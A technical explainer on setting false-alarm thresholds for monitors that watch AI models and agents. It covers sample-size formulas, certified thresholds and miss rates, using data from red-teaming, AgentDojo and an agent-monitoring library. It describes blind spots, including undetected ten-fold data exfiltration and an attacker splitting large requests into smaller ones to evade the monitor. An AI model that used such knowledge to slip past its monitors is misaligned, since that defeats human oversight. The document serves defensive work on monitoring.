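For mathematical reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, a standard collection, and got 90% and 26% of them right, respectively. A model trained to judge reasoning steps supplied the scores, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared each final answer with the correct one. An alarm on a correct solution counted as a false alarm. For red teaming, the researchers used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, as the verifier. They also scored the single exchanges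 in another data set, FineHarm, with a small model fine-tuned to detect harm token by token.

In the mathematics experiment, across ten runs, the confidence interval for the confidence rule's false-alarm rate stayed below the budget, and the average rule met its weaker guarantee. False alarms also stayed under control on the two harm data sets. On mathematics, the average rule detected more incorrect solutions and raised its alarms slightly earlier, as expected from its less cautious threshold. The paper doesn't give the size of the calibration sets, so we can't use the Beta law to check whether the gap between the two rules was as large as it should have been.

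DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate results for the average rule at a 20% budget. The delay is the average share of an unsafe output that the model had produced when the alarm came, counting only the outputs that the monitor caught.

| Outputs | Unsafe outputs detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80% | 35% |
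| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 26% |

Schirmer and colleagues describe the delay on mathematics as about half the sequence, but don't tie that figure to one budget. E-valuator, a more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores, detected 54% on the red-teaming conversations but raised its alarms later.

All four thresholds had the same budget and the same guarantee, yet detection ranged from about a third to nearly all, so calibration explains little of the difference between rows. The researchers attributed the contrast between the two harm data sets to the verifier, which had been trained for the task on FineHarm but not on the red-teaming data. When they replaced the mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra computation to obtain,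 detection at a 30% budget fell from over 90% to around 50%.

An operator with labelled unsafe outputs can use the same two rules to limit misses instead of false alarms. The threshold is then as strict as the limit on misses allows, and the number of unsafe outputs replaces n. On the mathematics data, this kept misses within the chosen limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when that limit was low.

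### Five, ten and twenty reference episodes

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, varied the number of normal episodes. The coding agent Codex wrote 40 programs that play Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. The researchers froze the programs and ran them in altered versions of the game, including one where the divers swim away from the submarine.

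Their monitor learned from *reference episodes*, which are runs of the same program in the unaltered game. It recorded the normal range of many statistics in these episodes, such as how often each kind of object appears or vanishes within 500 steps, and the fewest rescues made by each point in an episode. It kept only the ranges that also held in separate normal episodes and raised an alarm when any statistic left its range.

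Cao and colleagues counted false alarms per episode of the unaltered game, but counted misses per group of ten episodes. Each group combined one program with one alteration. A group was a failure if the program lost more than half of its performance, and the monitor missed the failure if it alarmed in fewer than five of the ten episodes. There were 295 failures. The last column gives the average false-alarm rate that the Beta law predicts for a monitor with a single score and its threshold at the maximum.

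| Reference episodes | False alarms | Failures missed | One score, 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | 8.5% (25) | 16.7% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 1.7% (5) | 9.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 3.1% (9) | 4.8% |

The false-alarm rates fall as the law would suggest, because a range taken from more episodes is wider and new normal episodes land outside it less often. The rates are averages over 40 programs, each with its own reference episodes, so they correspond to the mean. The rate for a single program could be well above or below these averages.

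However, the law doesn't explain the levels of the false-alarm rates. A range has two ends, which doubles the predicted rate for one statistic to 2/(n + 1), and each additional statistic adds another chance of a false alarm. The monitor's false-alarm rate should therefore have been higher than the values in the last column, but it was lower.

Screening the ranges on separate episodes probably accounts for much of this. If a statistic has only an upper limit, set at the maximum of n reference episodes, and h further normal episodes all stay below it, the limit is the maximum of all n + h episodes. A new normal episode then exceeds it with an average probability of 1/(n + h + 1). With 20 reference episodes and the ten separate ones used in the study, this is 1/31, or 3.2%. This is close to the observed 3.3% only by coincidence, because the monitor watched many statistics. Many of these statistics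 may also move together or take only a few values, either of which would reduce the number of separate opportunities for an alarm.

Screening also changes how many statistics the monitor watches. A limit set from five episodes has only a 5/15 chance of holding for ten more, compared with 20/30 for a limit set from 20. If the researchers used the same ten episodes to screen each version, the version with five reference episodes watched fewer statistics. That may be why it missed the most failures, even though narrower ranges should make a monitor more sensitive. Because the number of statistics changes, the combined false-alarm rate can't be calculated from n alone.

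The misses support only a rough conclusion, because the difference between 10 and 20 reference episodes is four failures out of 295, and most of the failures came from five alterations of the game. The miss rates are also low partly because the monitor is sensitive to any kind of change. With 20 reference episodes, it alarmed on 73% of the groups in which the game had changed but the program still worked.

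An operator can apply the Beta law exactly to many statistics by first combining them into one score per episode, such as the largest distance by which any statistic falls outside its range. The threshold for that score must come from validation episodes that were not used to set the ranges.

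## Choosing the number of episodes in advance

The Beta law depends on the number of episodes n and the rank r of the threshold, but not on the monitor or the shape of its scores. An operator can therefore calculate, before running any validation episodes, how many to collect. The number depends on what the operator requires of the threshold. A finite threshold whose true false-alarm rate stays within the budget on average needs the fewest episodes. A certified threshold needs about three times as many, and a threshold whose true rate is neither far above nor far below the budget needs even more.

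### Finite and certified thresholds

The conformal rule requires at least 1/α − 1 validation episodes to give a finite threshold with the average guarantee, which is 99 episodes for a budget of α = 1%.

For a certified threshold, the chance (1 − α)ⁿ that the highest score gives a true rate above α must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Dividing by ln(1 − α) reverses the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative. For a 1% budget and 95% confidence, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.99 is −0.01005, so n must be at least 298.1, which rounds up to 299 episodes. With fewer episodes, no score qualifies as a threshold, because even the highest score fails and lower scores have higher false-alarm rates.

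| Budget | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,151 | 1,497 | 2,301 |

Reducing the budget from 5% to 1% multiplies the number of episodes needed by five, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half.

When the budget α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence takes roughly 3/α episodes. The same approximation, known as the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of a fixed detector that has raised no alarms. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a benchmark of fraud against AI agents that make payments, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested one of their detectors on 80 samples of legitimate agent reasoning. It raised no alarms, and they reported a false-alarm rate of at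 most 3.8% (3/80) instead of zero.

Solving the certification formula for α gives the smallest budget that n episodes can support:

α = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For the operator's 40 episodes and 95% confidence, this is 7.2%.

### From tolerance limits to classifiers

The certification formula comes from industrial statistics. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, had asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. In response, the statistician Samuel Wilks invented *tolerance limits*, values computed from a sample that enclose a stated share of the population. His 1941 paper was about how large the sample must be. Proschan later distinguished limits that enclose the stated share on average from limits that enclose at least that share with a stated probability. These correspond, respectively, to the average guarantee and the confidence guarantee for an alarm threshold.

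Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948) extended the calculation to ranks below the maximum. It included graphs for samples of up to 500 and confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, so that engineers could read off the answer without evaluating the Beta distribution by hand.

Nuclear engineers use Wilks's formula to limit the number of computer simulations in a safety analysis. If they run a reactor model 59 times with randomly varied inputs, they can be 95% confident that the highest result, such as a peak temperature, is above the 95th percentile. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, the method became popular because it is simple and fits established regulation.

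Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, brought the same calculation to machine learning. Neyman-Pearson classification minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit, as an operator does with misses and false alarms. Their "umbrella algorithm" works with any classifier that produces a score. With normal episodes as the class whose errors it limits, the steps are:

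1. Split the normal episodes at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with the anomalous examples.
3. Score the other half and sort the scores.
4. For each rank, calculate the probability that a threshold there has a true false-alarm rate above α.
5. Use the lowest score for which this probability is at most δ.

Tong and colleagues tested the umbrella algorithm on 1,000 simulated data sets with a budget of 5%. Each data set had 1,000 points, about half of them normal. When the threshold was chosen so that at most 5% of the observed normal points exceeded it, the true rate was above 5% in about half the data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true rate within 5% in at least 95% of the data sets, as intended.

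The paper's formula for the minimum sample size is Wilks's formula. The paper correctly gives 59 episodes for a 5% budget and 95% confidence, but it swaps the episode counts in the next two examples. A 10% budget at 95% confidence needs 29 episodes, and a 5% budget at 90% confidence needs 45.

The minimum counts only the episodes used to set the threshold. The algorithm uses half of the normal episodes for training, so if the threshold needs 299, the total is 598. This matters most when the class whose error rate is being limited is rare. In one application, Tong and colleagues wanted to limit how often a classifier missed a future mass killing, and only 60 of 6,365 observations were of that kind. Half of them, 30, were left for setting the threshold. At 95% confidence, a 10% limit needs at least 29 and a 5% limit needs at least 59, so there were enough for the 10% limit but far too few for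 the 5% limit.

### When the threshold can drop below the maximum

With more episodes than the minimum, the operator can certify a lower threshold and catch more misbehaviour. The r-th highest score qualifies as a threshold if, under the Beta law, its true false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. That probability equals the chance that fewer than r of the n episodes come from the most suspicious fraction α of normal behaviour. For the second-highest score, with α and δ both 5%, this is the chance of zero or one such episode. With 93 episodes, the chance of none is 0.85% and the chance of exactly one is 4.15%, for a total just under 5%. With 92 episodes, the total is 5.2%, so the operator needs at least 93 to use the second-highest score.

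| Rank from the top | 10% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget | Average true rate, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 2.6% |

All of these numbers are for 95% confidence. The last column applies to the episode counts in the 5% column.

The table shows that with a 5% budget and 59 to 92 episodes, the threshold is the highest score. Adding episodes within that range can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, which gives more confidence than the operator asked for but also more misses. At 93 episodes, the threshold drops to the second-highest score, so an operator who can't reach 93 is better off planning for 59 than for 80. The operator has to decide this before seeing the scores, because dropping 21 of 80 episodes based on their scores would invalidate the guarantee.

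Hallee and Metzroth (2017) calculated how far above the true quantile such thresholds tend to be. For a standard normal distribution, 5% of results exceed 1.645. The highest of 59 results averages about 2.31, which is 41% too high. The second-highest of 93 averages 2.12 and the third-highest of 124 averages 2.03, so increasing the sample from 59 to 124 roughly halves the excess. They warn that a limit based on 59 results can be overly conservative.

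The gap closes slowly after that. With a 5% budget, the average true rate of a certified threshold doesn't reach 4% until there are more than 1,100 episodes.

The next table uses Gao's data sets for language models and agents to show which ranks realistic numbers of cases support, with a 5% budget at 95% confidence. The test rates are for monitors that read the model's activations.

| Data set | Normal cases | Certified rank | Rate exceeded in one set out of 20 | Average true rate | False alarms on test cases |
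|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 1 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The average guarantee would have allowed ranks 3, 5 and 18. The high-stakes and AgentDojo datasets each needed 24 more cases, for totals of 93 and 124, to reach the next certified rank. All three test rates were below the budget, as they usually should be when the average true rate is 1.4% to 3.2%. Detection at these thresholds ranged from 5% to 72%, so a certified rank doesn't ensure that a monitor is useful.

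### A true rate close to the budget

Certification sets only an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate. An operator who also wants to avoid an unnecessarily strict threshold can require the true rate to lie within ε of a target rate α, with confidence 1 − δ. Kirkpatrick published tables of sample sizes for tolerance limits of this kind. Umsonst and colleagues derive three formulas for the required sample size, none of which depends on the distribution of the scores.

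For a target of 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, the true rate should be between 3% and 7% for at least 95% of validation sets. The three formulas give very different numbers of episodes for meeting this requirement.

The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* compares the observed share of scores above a threshold with the true share. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nε²), the two differ by at most ε at every possible threshold. This requires

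n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 3.689/0.0008 = 4,611.

*Chebyshev's inequality* limits the probability that a random quantity is at least ε away from its mean to its variance divided by ε². Inserting the variance of the true false-alarm rate gives

n ≥ α(1 − α)/(δε²) − 2 = 2,373.

The *binomial formula* uses the fact that each episode either exceeds the threshold or doesn't, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. From a nearly exact confidence interval for that distribution, Umsonst and colleagues obtain

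n ≥ (A + √(A² + B))², where

A = z√(α(1 − α)) / (2ε) and B = (2(½ − α)z² + 2 − α) / (3ε).

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/2. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. In the example, A is 10.68 and B is 90.1, so n must be at least 624.

Each formula also needs a sample size for which the target falls exactly on a rank. For a 5% target, this means rounding up to a multiple of 20, or to one less than a multiple of 20 for Chebyshev:

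| Formula | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 4,620 | 6,640 |
| Chebyshev | 2,379 | 11,879 |
| Binomial | 640 | 1,040 |

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz figure is large because it covers every threshold at once, including those where half of normal episodes would raise an alarm. The observed share of alarms varies much more at those thresholds than at ones where the share is near 5%. The formula doesn't contain α, so it gives about the same number of episodes whatever the target.

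Chebyshev's inequality applies to a single threshold and accounts for the smaller variance near 5%. But it uses only the variance, so it allows for extreme deviations that the Beta law makes very unlikely. The number of episodes it requires is proportional to 1/δ, so it rises fivefold between 95% and 99% confidence and becomes the largest of the three.

The binomial formula uses nearly the full distribution at a single threshold. Umsonst and colleagues argue that no guarantee valid for all score distributions can do better, but the Beta law shows that fewer than 640 episodes can be enough. With 459 episodes and a threshold at the 23rd-highest score, the true rate is outside 3% to 7% in only 4.7% of validation sets. The formula gives a larger number because the confidence interval is wider on one side, and it applies the wider margin to both sides.

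All three formulas grow roughly with 1/ε². Narrowing the margin from 2 points to 1 raises the binomial figure from 640 to 2,180.

If the target is 5%, about half of validation sets will give a true rate above 5%, even with a margin around the target. An operator whose limit is 7% can aim for 5% with a margin of 2 points. The true rate is then below 7% with at least 95% confidence, and the threshold is unlikely to be so strict that the rate falls below 3%.

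### Several detectors sharing one budget

A monitor whose detectors share one budget needs many more episodes. With the 0.2% that each of agentnorm's five detectors gets, even the average guarantee takes 499 runs. Certification takes more still, because each detector has its own chance of an unlucky threshold. If each of the five has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one exceeds its share could be as high as 25%. Dividing δ by five as well requires

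n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.998) = 2,301 runs,

compared with 299 for a single score. The same runs can serve all five detectors, so this is the total number. An unequal division of the budget doesn't lower it, because the detector with the smallest share then needs the most runs.

Even with enough runs, dividing the false-alarm budget among detectors tends to leave some of it unused, because detectors often flag the same runs. The developer of agentnorm measured this on 8,000 synthetic runs. At a 1% budget, the five detectors together flagged 0.7% of 2,400 held-out normal runs (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.2%).

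Srivastava and Paul avoid dividing the budget among detectors by setting it on a single combined score. They report that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of normal sessions, would together flag 47%. Seven independent detectors would flag 52%, so theirs overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would. With a 10% budget on the combined score, the system flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of normal sessions in three replications.

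Agentnorm keeps its detectors separate because an engineer can see from a single score that something is wrong, but not what. An operator can get most of the benefits of both separate detectors and a single score by putting the detectors on a common scale, using the largest value as the episode's score, and reporting which detector produced it. This leaves one threshold, which 299 episodes are enough to certify for a 1% budget. The episodes used to fit the common scale must be separate from these 299.

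Guaranteeing a false-alarm limit separately for each kind of task also multiplies the number of episodes needed. The overall false-alarm rate can be low even when the rate in one group is much higher. In Gao's AgentDojo tests, a monitor that used only visible text raised false alarms on 2 of 75 normal cases (2.7%) at the 5% budget. Both were in the group of tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14%. Certifying a 5% limit in each of four groups takes 59 episodes per group, or 236 in total. For 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once, each group needs 86 episodes, or 344 in total.

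### Trying several candidates

Looking for the best threshold can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an operator with a 5% budget collects 59 episodes, thinks the highest score is too high to use, collects another 59 and uses the lower of the two maxima. Each maximum has a 4.8% chance of being too low, but the lower of the two has a 9.5% chance. The operator should instead combine the two sets. With 118 episodes, the second-highest score is certified, so the operator can use it instead of the highest and keep the guarantee.

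The same problem arises when an operator tries several monitors on one set of episodes and keeps the one that looks best. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For a 1% budget and 95% confidence overall, this gives:

| Candidate monitors | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 459 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 100 | 757 |

The increase is modest because the required number of episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. An operator who will deploy one of five candidates needs 459 episodes. Running five detectors together requires 2,301, because they must split the false-alarm budget as well as δ.

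The umbrella algorithm's search over ranks needs no correction, because the chosen rank depends only on n, α and δ and can be calculated before the operator sees any scores. Raising the threshold afterwards is also safe, because it can't increase the false-alarm rate. Lowering it is safe only if the sample is large enough for a guarantee that covers every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a guarantee with 4,620 episodes. With 95% confidence, the observed false-alarm rate is then within 2 percentage points of the true rate at whichever threshold the operator picks after studying the scores.

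Repeated checking during collection causes a similar problem. The developer of agentnorm simulated streams of 10,000 normal runs with a constant alarm rate of 1%, and tested after every run whether the rate had risen above 1%. Each test had a 5% significance level, but 35% of the streams failed at least one test. When each stream was tested only once, at the end, 4% failed. Operators who recalculate a threshold after every new episode and stop when the result suits them accumulate error in the same way, so they should fix the number of episodes in advance.

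### From a budget to a plan

The next table lists all the targets, with 95% confidence for each except the average guarantee. The last column uses the binomial formula with a margin of half the budget on each side, which for a 1% budget means a true rate between 0.5% and 1.5%.

| Budget | Finite threshold, average guarantee | Certified at the highest score | Certified at the second-highest score | True rate within half the budget |
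|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 22 | 90 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 | 200 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 440 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1,497 | 2,371 | 11,500 |

Planning for the second-highest score also keeps a single odd episode, such as the run that met a website outage, from setting the threshold.

An operator can plan the collection in seven steps:

1. **Set the budget** from the number of false alarms that people can handle. The operator in the running example has chosen 1%.
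2. **Count the thresholds and candidates.** Divide α and δ by the number of detectors that will run together. If the operator will pick one of several monitors, divide only δ. The example has one monitor with one score, so both stay as they are.
3. **Choose the target.** Every alarm in the example stops a run and calls a person, and there is only one validation set, so a certified threshold is appropriate.
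4. **Find n and the rank.** For a 1% budget, these are 299 episodes and the highest score, or 473 and the second-highest.
5. **Allow for losses.** Some planned runs crash or turn out not to be normal. Gao set aside 119 AgentDojo cases for calibration and got 100 usable normal scores, and another 119 cases for testing gave only 75. At these yields, 299 usable episodes require between 356 and 475 planned ones. They should all come from the same version of the agent. If the version changes weekly, as agentnorm's developer expects, 299 usable episodes means 43 a day.
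6. **Write down n, the rank and the reasons for excluding an episode** before looking at any scores. The reasons can include a crash or evidence of misbehaviour, but not a high score.
7. **Recalculate the rank if the final number differs from the plan** for reasons unrelated to the scores. With 450 episodes instead of 473, the certified threshold is the highest score, not the second-highest. If there are fewer than 299, the operator can calculate the smallest budget they support, which is 2% for 150 episodes, and decide whether people can handle that many alarms.

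## How much misbehaviour the threshold misses

The sample sizes calculated so far limit false alarms but not misses. A threshold certified for a 1% false-alarm budget might catch nearly every misbehaving episode or almost none, depending on how far the scores of misbehaving episodes lie above those of normal ones. The number of validation episodes also affects how many are missed, because it affects how high the threshold is set.

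### A formula for the misses

Suppose that the threshold is the highest of n normal scores. The monitor then catches a misbehaving episode with score s only if all n normal scores are below s. Write F₀(s) for the share of all normal episodes that score below s. If the n episodes are independent and there are no ties, all of them are below s with probability F₀(s)ⁿ. Misbehaving episodes have different scores, so we average over the score S₁ of a randomly chosen one:

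false-negative rate = 1 − E[F₀(S₁)ⁿ].

This is an average over misbehaving episodes and also over the sets of n validation episodes that the operator might have collected.

If the threshold is the highest of 40 normal episodes' scores, the monitor has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of catching a misbehaving episode that outscores exactly 99% of normal episodes. If the threshold is the highest of 299 scores, the chance is only 5%. Any threshold certified for a 1% budget will miss this episode in at least 95% of validation sets, because in those sets the threshold has to be at least as high as the score that 1% of normal episodes exceed, which is this episode's score.

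If the threshold is always set to the highest validation score, each additional validation episode makes the monitor less likely to catch a given misbehaving episode, unless that episode scores higher than any normal episode could. With n validation episodes, a monitor whose scores are unrelated to misbehaviour catches an average of 1/(n + 1) of misbehaving episodes, which is also its average false-alarm rate.

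A monitor that abstains misses all misbehaviour. With a 1% budget, the conformal rule abstains at 98 validation episodes and needs at least 99 to catch any misbehaviour. The agentnorm library has a similar problem when an agent's version changes. It has no history for the new version, so it switches off its detectors for the order and number of calls. In a simulation of this situation, it caught none of 1,000 runs with bursts of repeated calls or extra calls.

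### An example with two bell curves

Suppose the scores of normal episodes follow N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of misbehaving episodes follow N(3,1). Let Φ be the distribution function of N(0,1). A fixed threshold t has a false-alarm rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a false-negative rate of Φ(t − 3). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, t is 1.645, and the monitor misses Φ(−1.355), or 9%, of misbehaving episodes.

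The next table compares such fixed thresholds with the highest of n normal scores. The third column gives the misses at a fixed threshold whose false-alarm rate equals the average in the second column. The last column comes from the formula above.

| Episodes | Average false-alarm rate of the maximum | Missed by a fixed threshold with that rate | Missed by the maximum, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
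| 19 | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 15% | 22% |
| 59 | 1.7% (1/60) | 19% | 26% |
| 99 | 1% | 25% | 32% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 39% | 45% |
| 499 | 0.2% | 45% | 51% |

The maximum misses more than the fixed threshold in every row because it varies from one validation set to the next. When it is low, the monitor gains few detections, since it was already catching most of the misbehaviour, but when it is high, the monitor loses many. The same is true of any monitor whose detection rate rises more and more slowly as the false-alarm rate increases.

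With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the ideal threshold misses 25% of misbehaviour. Setting the threshold at the highest score among 40 validation episodes misses only 22%, because that threshold is usually too low and causes too many false alarms. With about 50 episodes, the maximum misses 25%, but false alarms still average twice the budget. With 99 episodes, false alarms average exactly 1%, but misses rise to 32%. With 10,000 episodes, using the maximum would miss 79%.

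A single operator can be far from these averages. With 40 episodes, the central 90% of thresholds have false-negative rates between 6% and 51%.

### The price of certification

This table uses the same two distributions to show how much misbehaviour a certified threshold misses when the budget is 5% and the confidence level is 95%.

| Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
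| Exact 5% threshold, known from unlimited data | 5% | 9% |
| Average guarantee, third-highest of 59 | 5% | 11% |
| Certified, highest of 59 | 1.7% | 26% |
| Certified, highest of 92 | 1.1% | 31% |
| Certified, second-highest of 93 | 2.1% | 20% |
| Certified, third-highest of 124 | 2.4% | 18% |

With 59 episodes, the fewest that allow certification at this budget, certifying the threshold raises the miss rate from 11% to 26%. Most of the increase comes from the lower false-alarm rate. Even a fixed threshold would miss 19% instead of 9% if its false-alarm rate were 1/60 instead of 5%. The rest comes from variation in the maximum.

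The share of misbehaviour missed rises by 5 percentage points, to 31%, as the number of validation episodes grows from 59 to 92. With 93 episodes, the threshold can be lowered to the second-highest score, and the share missed falls to 20%.

For the 1% budget in the running example, the exact threshold would miss 25% of misbehaviour. The certified threshold misses 45% with 299 episodes and 39% with 473. These figures depend on the assumed distributions. If misbehaving scores followed N(6,1), all three thresholds would catch nearly all misbehaviour, so certification would add almost no misses.

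### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often report how well a monitor ranks episodes instead of how much misbehaviour it catches at a particular threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random misbehaving episode scores higher than a random normal one, with a tie counting as half. For the ten normal and five misbehaving scores in the first section, 42 of the 50 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A threshold at the highest normal score still missed four of the five misbehaving episodes.

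AUROC is the detection rate in the formula above for n = 1, when a misbehaving episode has to outscore only one normal episode. At a threshold set from the maximum of 59, it has to outscore all 59. Success at one says little about success at the other, as two invented monitors show:

- In one, 5% of normal episodes outscore every misbehaving episode, and the other 95% score below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.95, but with a 1% budget it catches nothing.
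- In the other, 95% of misbehaving episodes outscore every normal episode, and the remaining 5% score below all of them. Its AUROC is also 0.95, and it catches 95% at any budget.

Gao compared AUROC with detection at certified thresholds. Some monitors used only the visible text, and others combined the text with the model's activations. The percentages for each budget are the share of misbehaviour detected, followed by the share of normal test cases that raised a false alarm.

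| Data set | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 38%, 0.3% | 67%, 5.0% |
| High-stakes inputs | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61%, 4.7% | 74%, 11.8% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5%, 2.7% | 58%, 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | Text and activations | 0.799 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20.0% |

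On high-stakes inputs, using activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but detection at the 5% false-alarm budget from 38% to 64%. Someone who looked only at AUROC might have decided that activations weren't worth using. Even with them, the monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes inputs. Gao had set a requirement of 80% detection at both budgets before looking at how the thresholds performed, and no monitor met it. The 58% detection on AgentDojo is less impressive than it looks, because the false-alarm rate was twice the budget.

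The monitor mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo but caught none of 38 cases. Part of that contrast arises because the AUROC was calculated over individual attempts at a task, while the detection rate was calculated over cases of up to ten attempts each. At the 10% budget, the monitor caught four of the 38 cases.

### Too few episodes or overlapping scores

A monitor can miss misbehaviour because a small validation set forces the threshold up, or because misbehaving episodes score no higher than many normal ones. More validation episodes help only with the first problem. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for robot warning systems. With unlimited data, the overlap between safe and unsafe scores determines the best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms. With limited data, the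 designer has to be more cautious.

In the example with two bell curves, the certified threshold from 59 validation episodes misses 26% of misbehaviour. Of this, 9 percentage points come from the overlap between the curves and would remain with any number of episodes. The other 17 points would gradually disappear with more data.

On real data, comparing the certified threshold with a less cautious one gives a rough idea of the two shares. For the refusal monitor based on activations, Gao reports detection both with and without certification:

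| Budget | Missed, certified | Missed, not certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 25% |
| 10% | 22% | 19% |

Most of the misses come from overlap. Certification accounts for only about 3 points in each row, and at the 10% budget the uncertified threshold gained its 3 points partly by exceeding the budget. Gao later used more of the available data to set the threshold, but detection still fell short of the required level.

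High-stakes inputs are different because only 69 normal inputs were available for setting the threshold. At the 5% budget, the certified threshold was the highest of the 69 scores, and the monitor that combined text and activations missed 36% of high-stakes inputs. At the 10% budget, the threshold was the third-highest score. This reduced the misses to 26%, and only 2.3% of normal test inputs raised an alarm, which is also within the 5% budget. The small number of validation inputs therefore probably accounts for at least 10 of the 36 percentage points.

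If overlap is the problem, the operator has to improve the monitor, and a higher AUROC can be a misleading goal. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to separate the two classes specifically at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% threshold detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% false-alarm limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

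### A tenfold result that raises no alarm

The developer of agentnorm measured detection by planting anomalies, one at a time, in the 2,400 held-out synthetic runs described earlier.

The monitor caught every run that used a tool the agent had never used before, and 99% of runs with three extra calls. It did much worse when a single tool call returned too much data:

| Size of the result | Detected, 1% budget | Detected, 20% budget |
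|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| 30 times normal | 26.1% | 67.1% |
| 100 times normal | 69.3% | not reported |

An agent that copied out ten times the usual amount of data would thus go unnoticed in 19 cases out of 20.

The cause is the *heavy tail* of normal result sizes, which means very large results are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose one normal run in 300 returns 50 times the typical amount. If only 0.2% of normal runs may exceed the threshold, it has to be at least that high, so a run that returns ten times the typical amount is far below it. In the developer's test, the threshold for data volume was 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.

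Overlap is again the problem, so collecting more runs would only locate the high threshold more precisely. A budget twenty times as large still left more than two thirds of the tenfold results undetected. Comparing each result with earlier results of the same query might give a better score, if sizes vary less within a query than across all results. The threshold could then be lower without causing more false alarms.

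The developer regards these figures as an upper bound on what the monitor would catch if an attacker adapted to it. An attacker who knows that hundredfold results raise alarms can make several smaller requests, although other detectors may then flag the number of calls.

### Setting the threshold on misbehaving episodes

An operator with labelled examples of misbehaviour can limit misses directly. Let ε be the largest acceptable false-negative rate and m the number of labelled misbehaving episodes. For a candidate threshold, let k be the number of these episodes that score at or below it, and so raise no alarm. With high scores suspicious, the average rule of Schirmer and colleagues takes the highest threshold for which

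(k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ ε.

This rule mirrors the one for false alarms. With 19 misbehaving episodes and a 5% limit on misses, k must be 0, so the threshold goes just below the lowest misbehaving score. With 39 episodes, k can be 1, so one of them can score at or below the threshold.

The rule needs at least 1/ε − 1 misbehaving episodes. With fewer, not even k = 0 satisfies the inequality, and the monitor can guarantee the limit only by raising an alarm on every episode. Having too few normal episodes has the opposite effect, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

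Randomising between a threshold and an alarm on everything helps only a little. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues show that any rule that relies only on the order of the scores, and guarantees the limit for every score distribution, can have a false-alarm rate as high as

1 − (m + 1)ε

or higher. For ten misbehaving episodes and a 5% limit, this is 45%.

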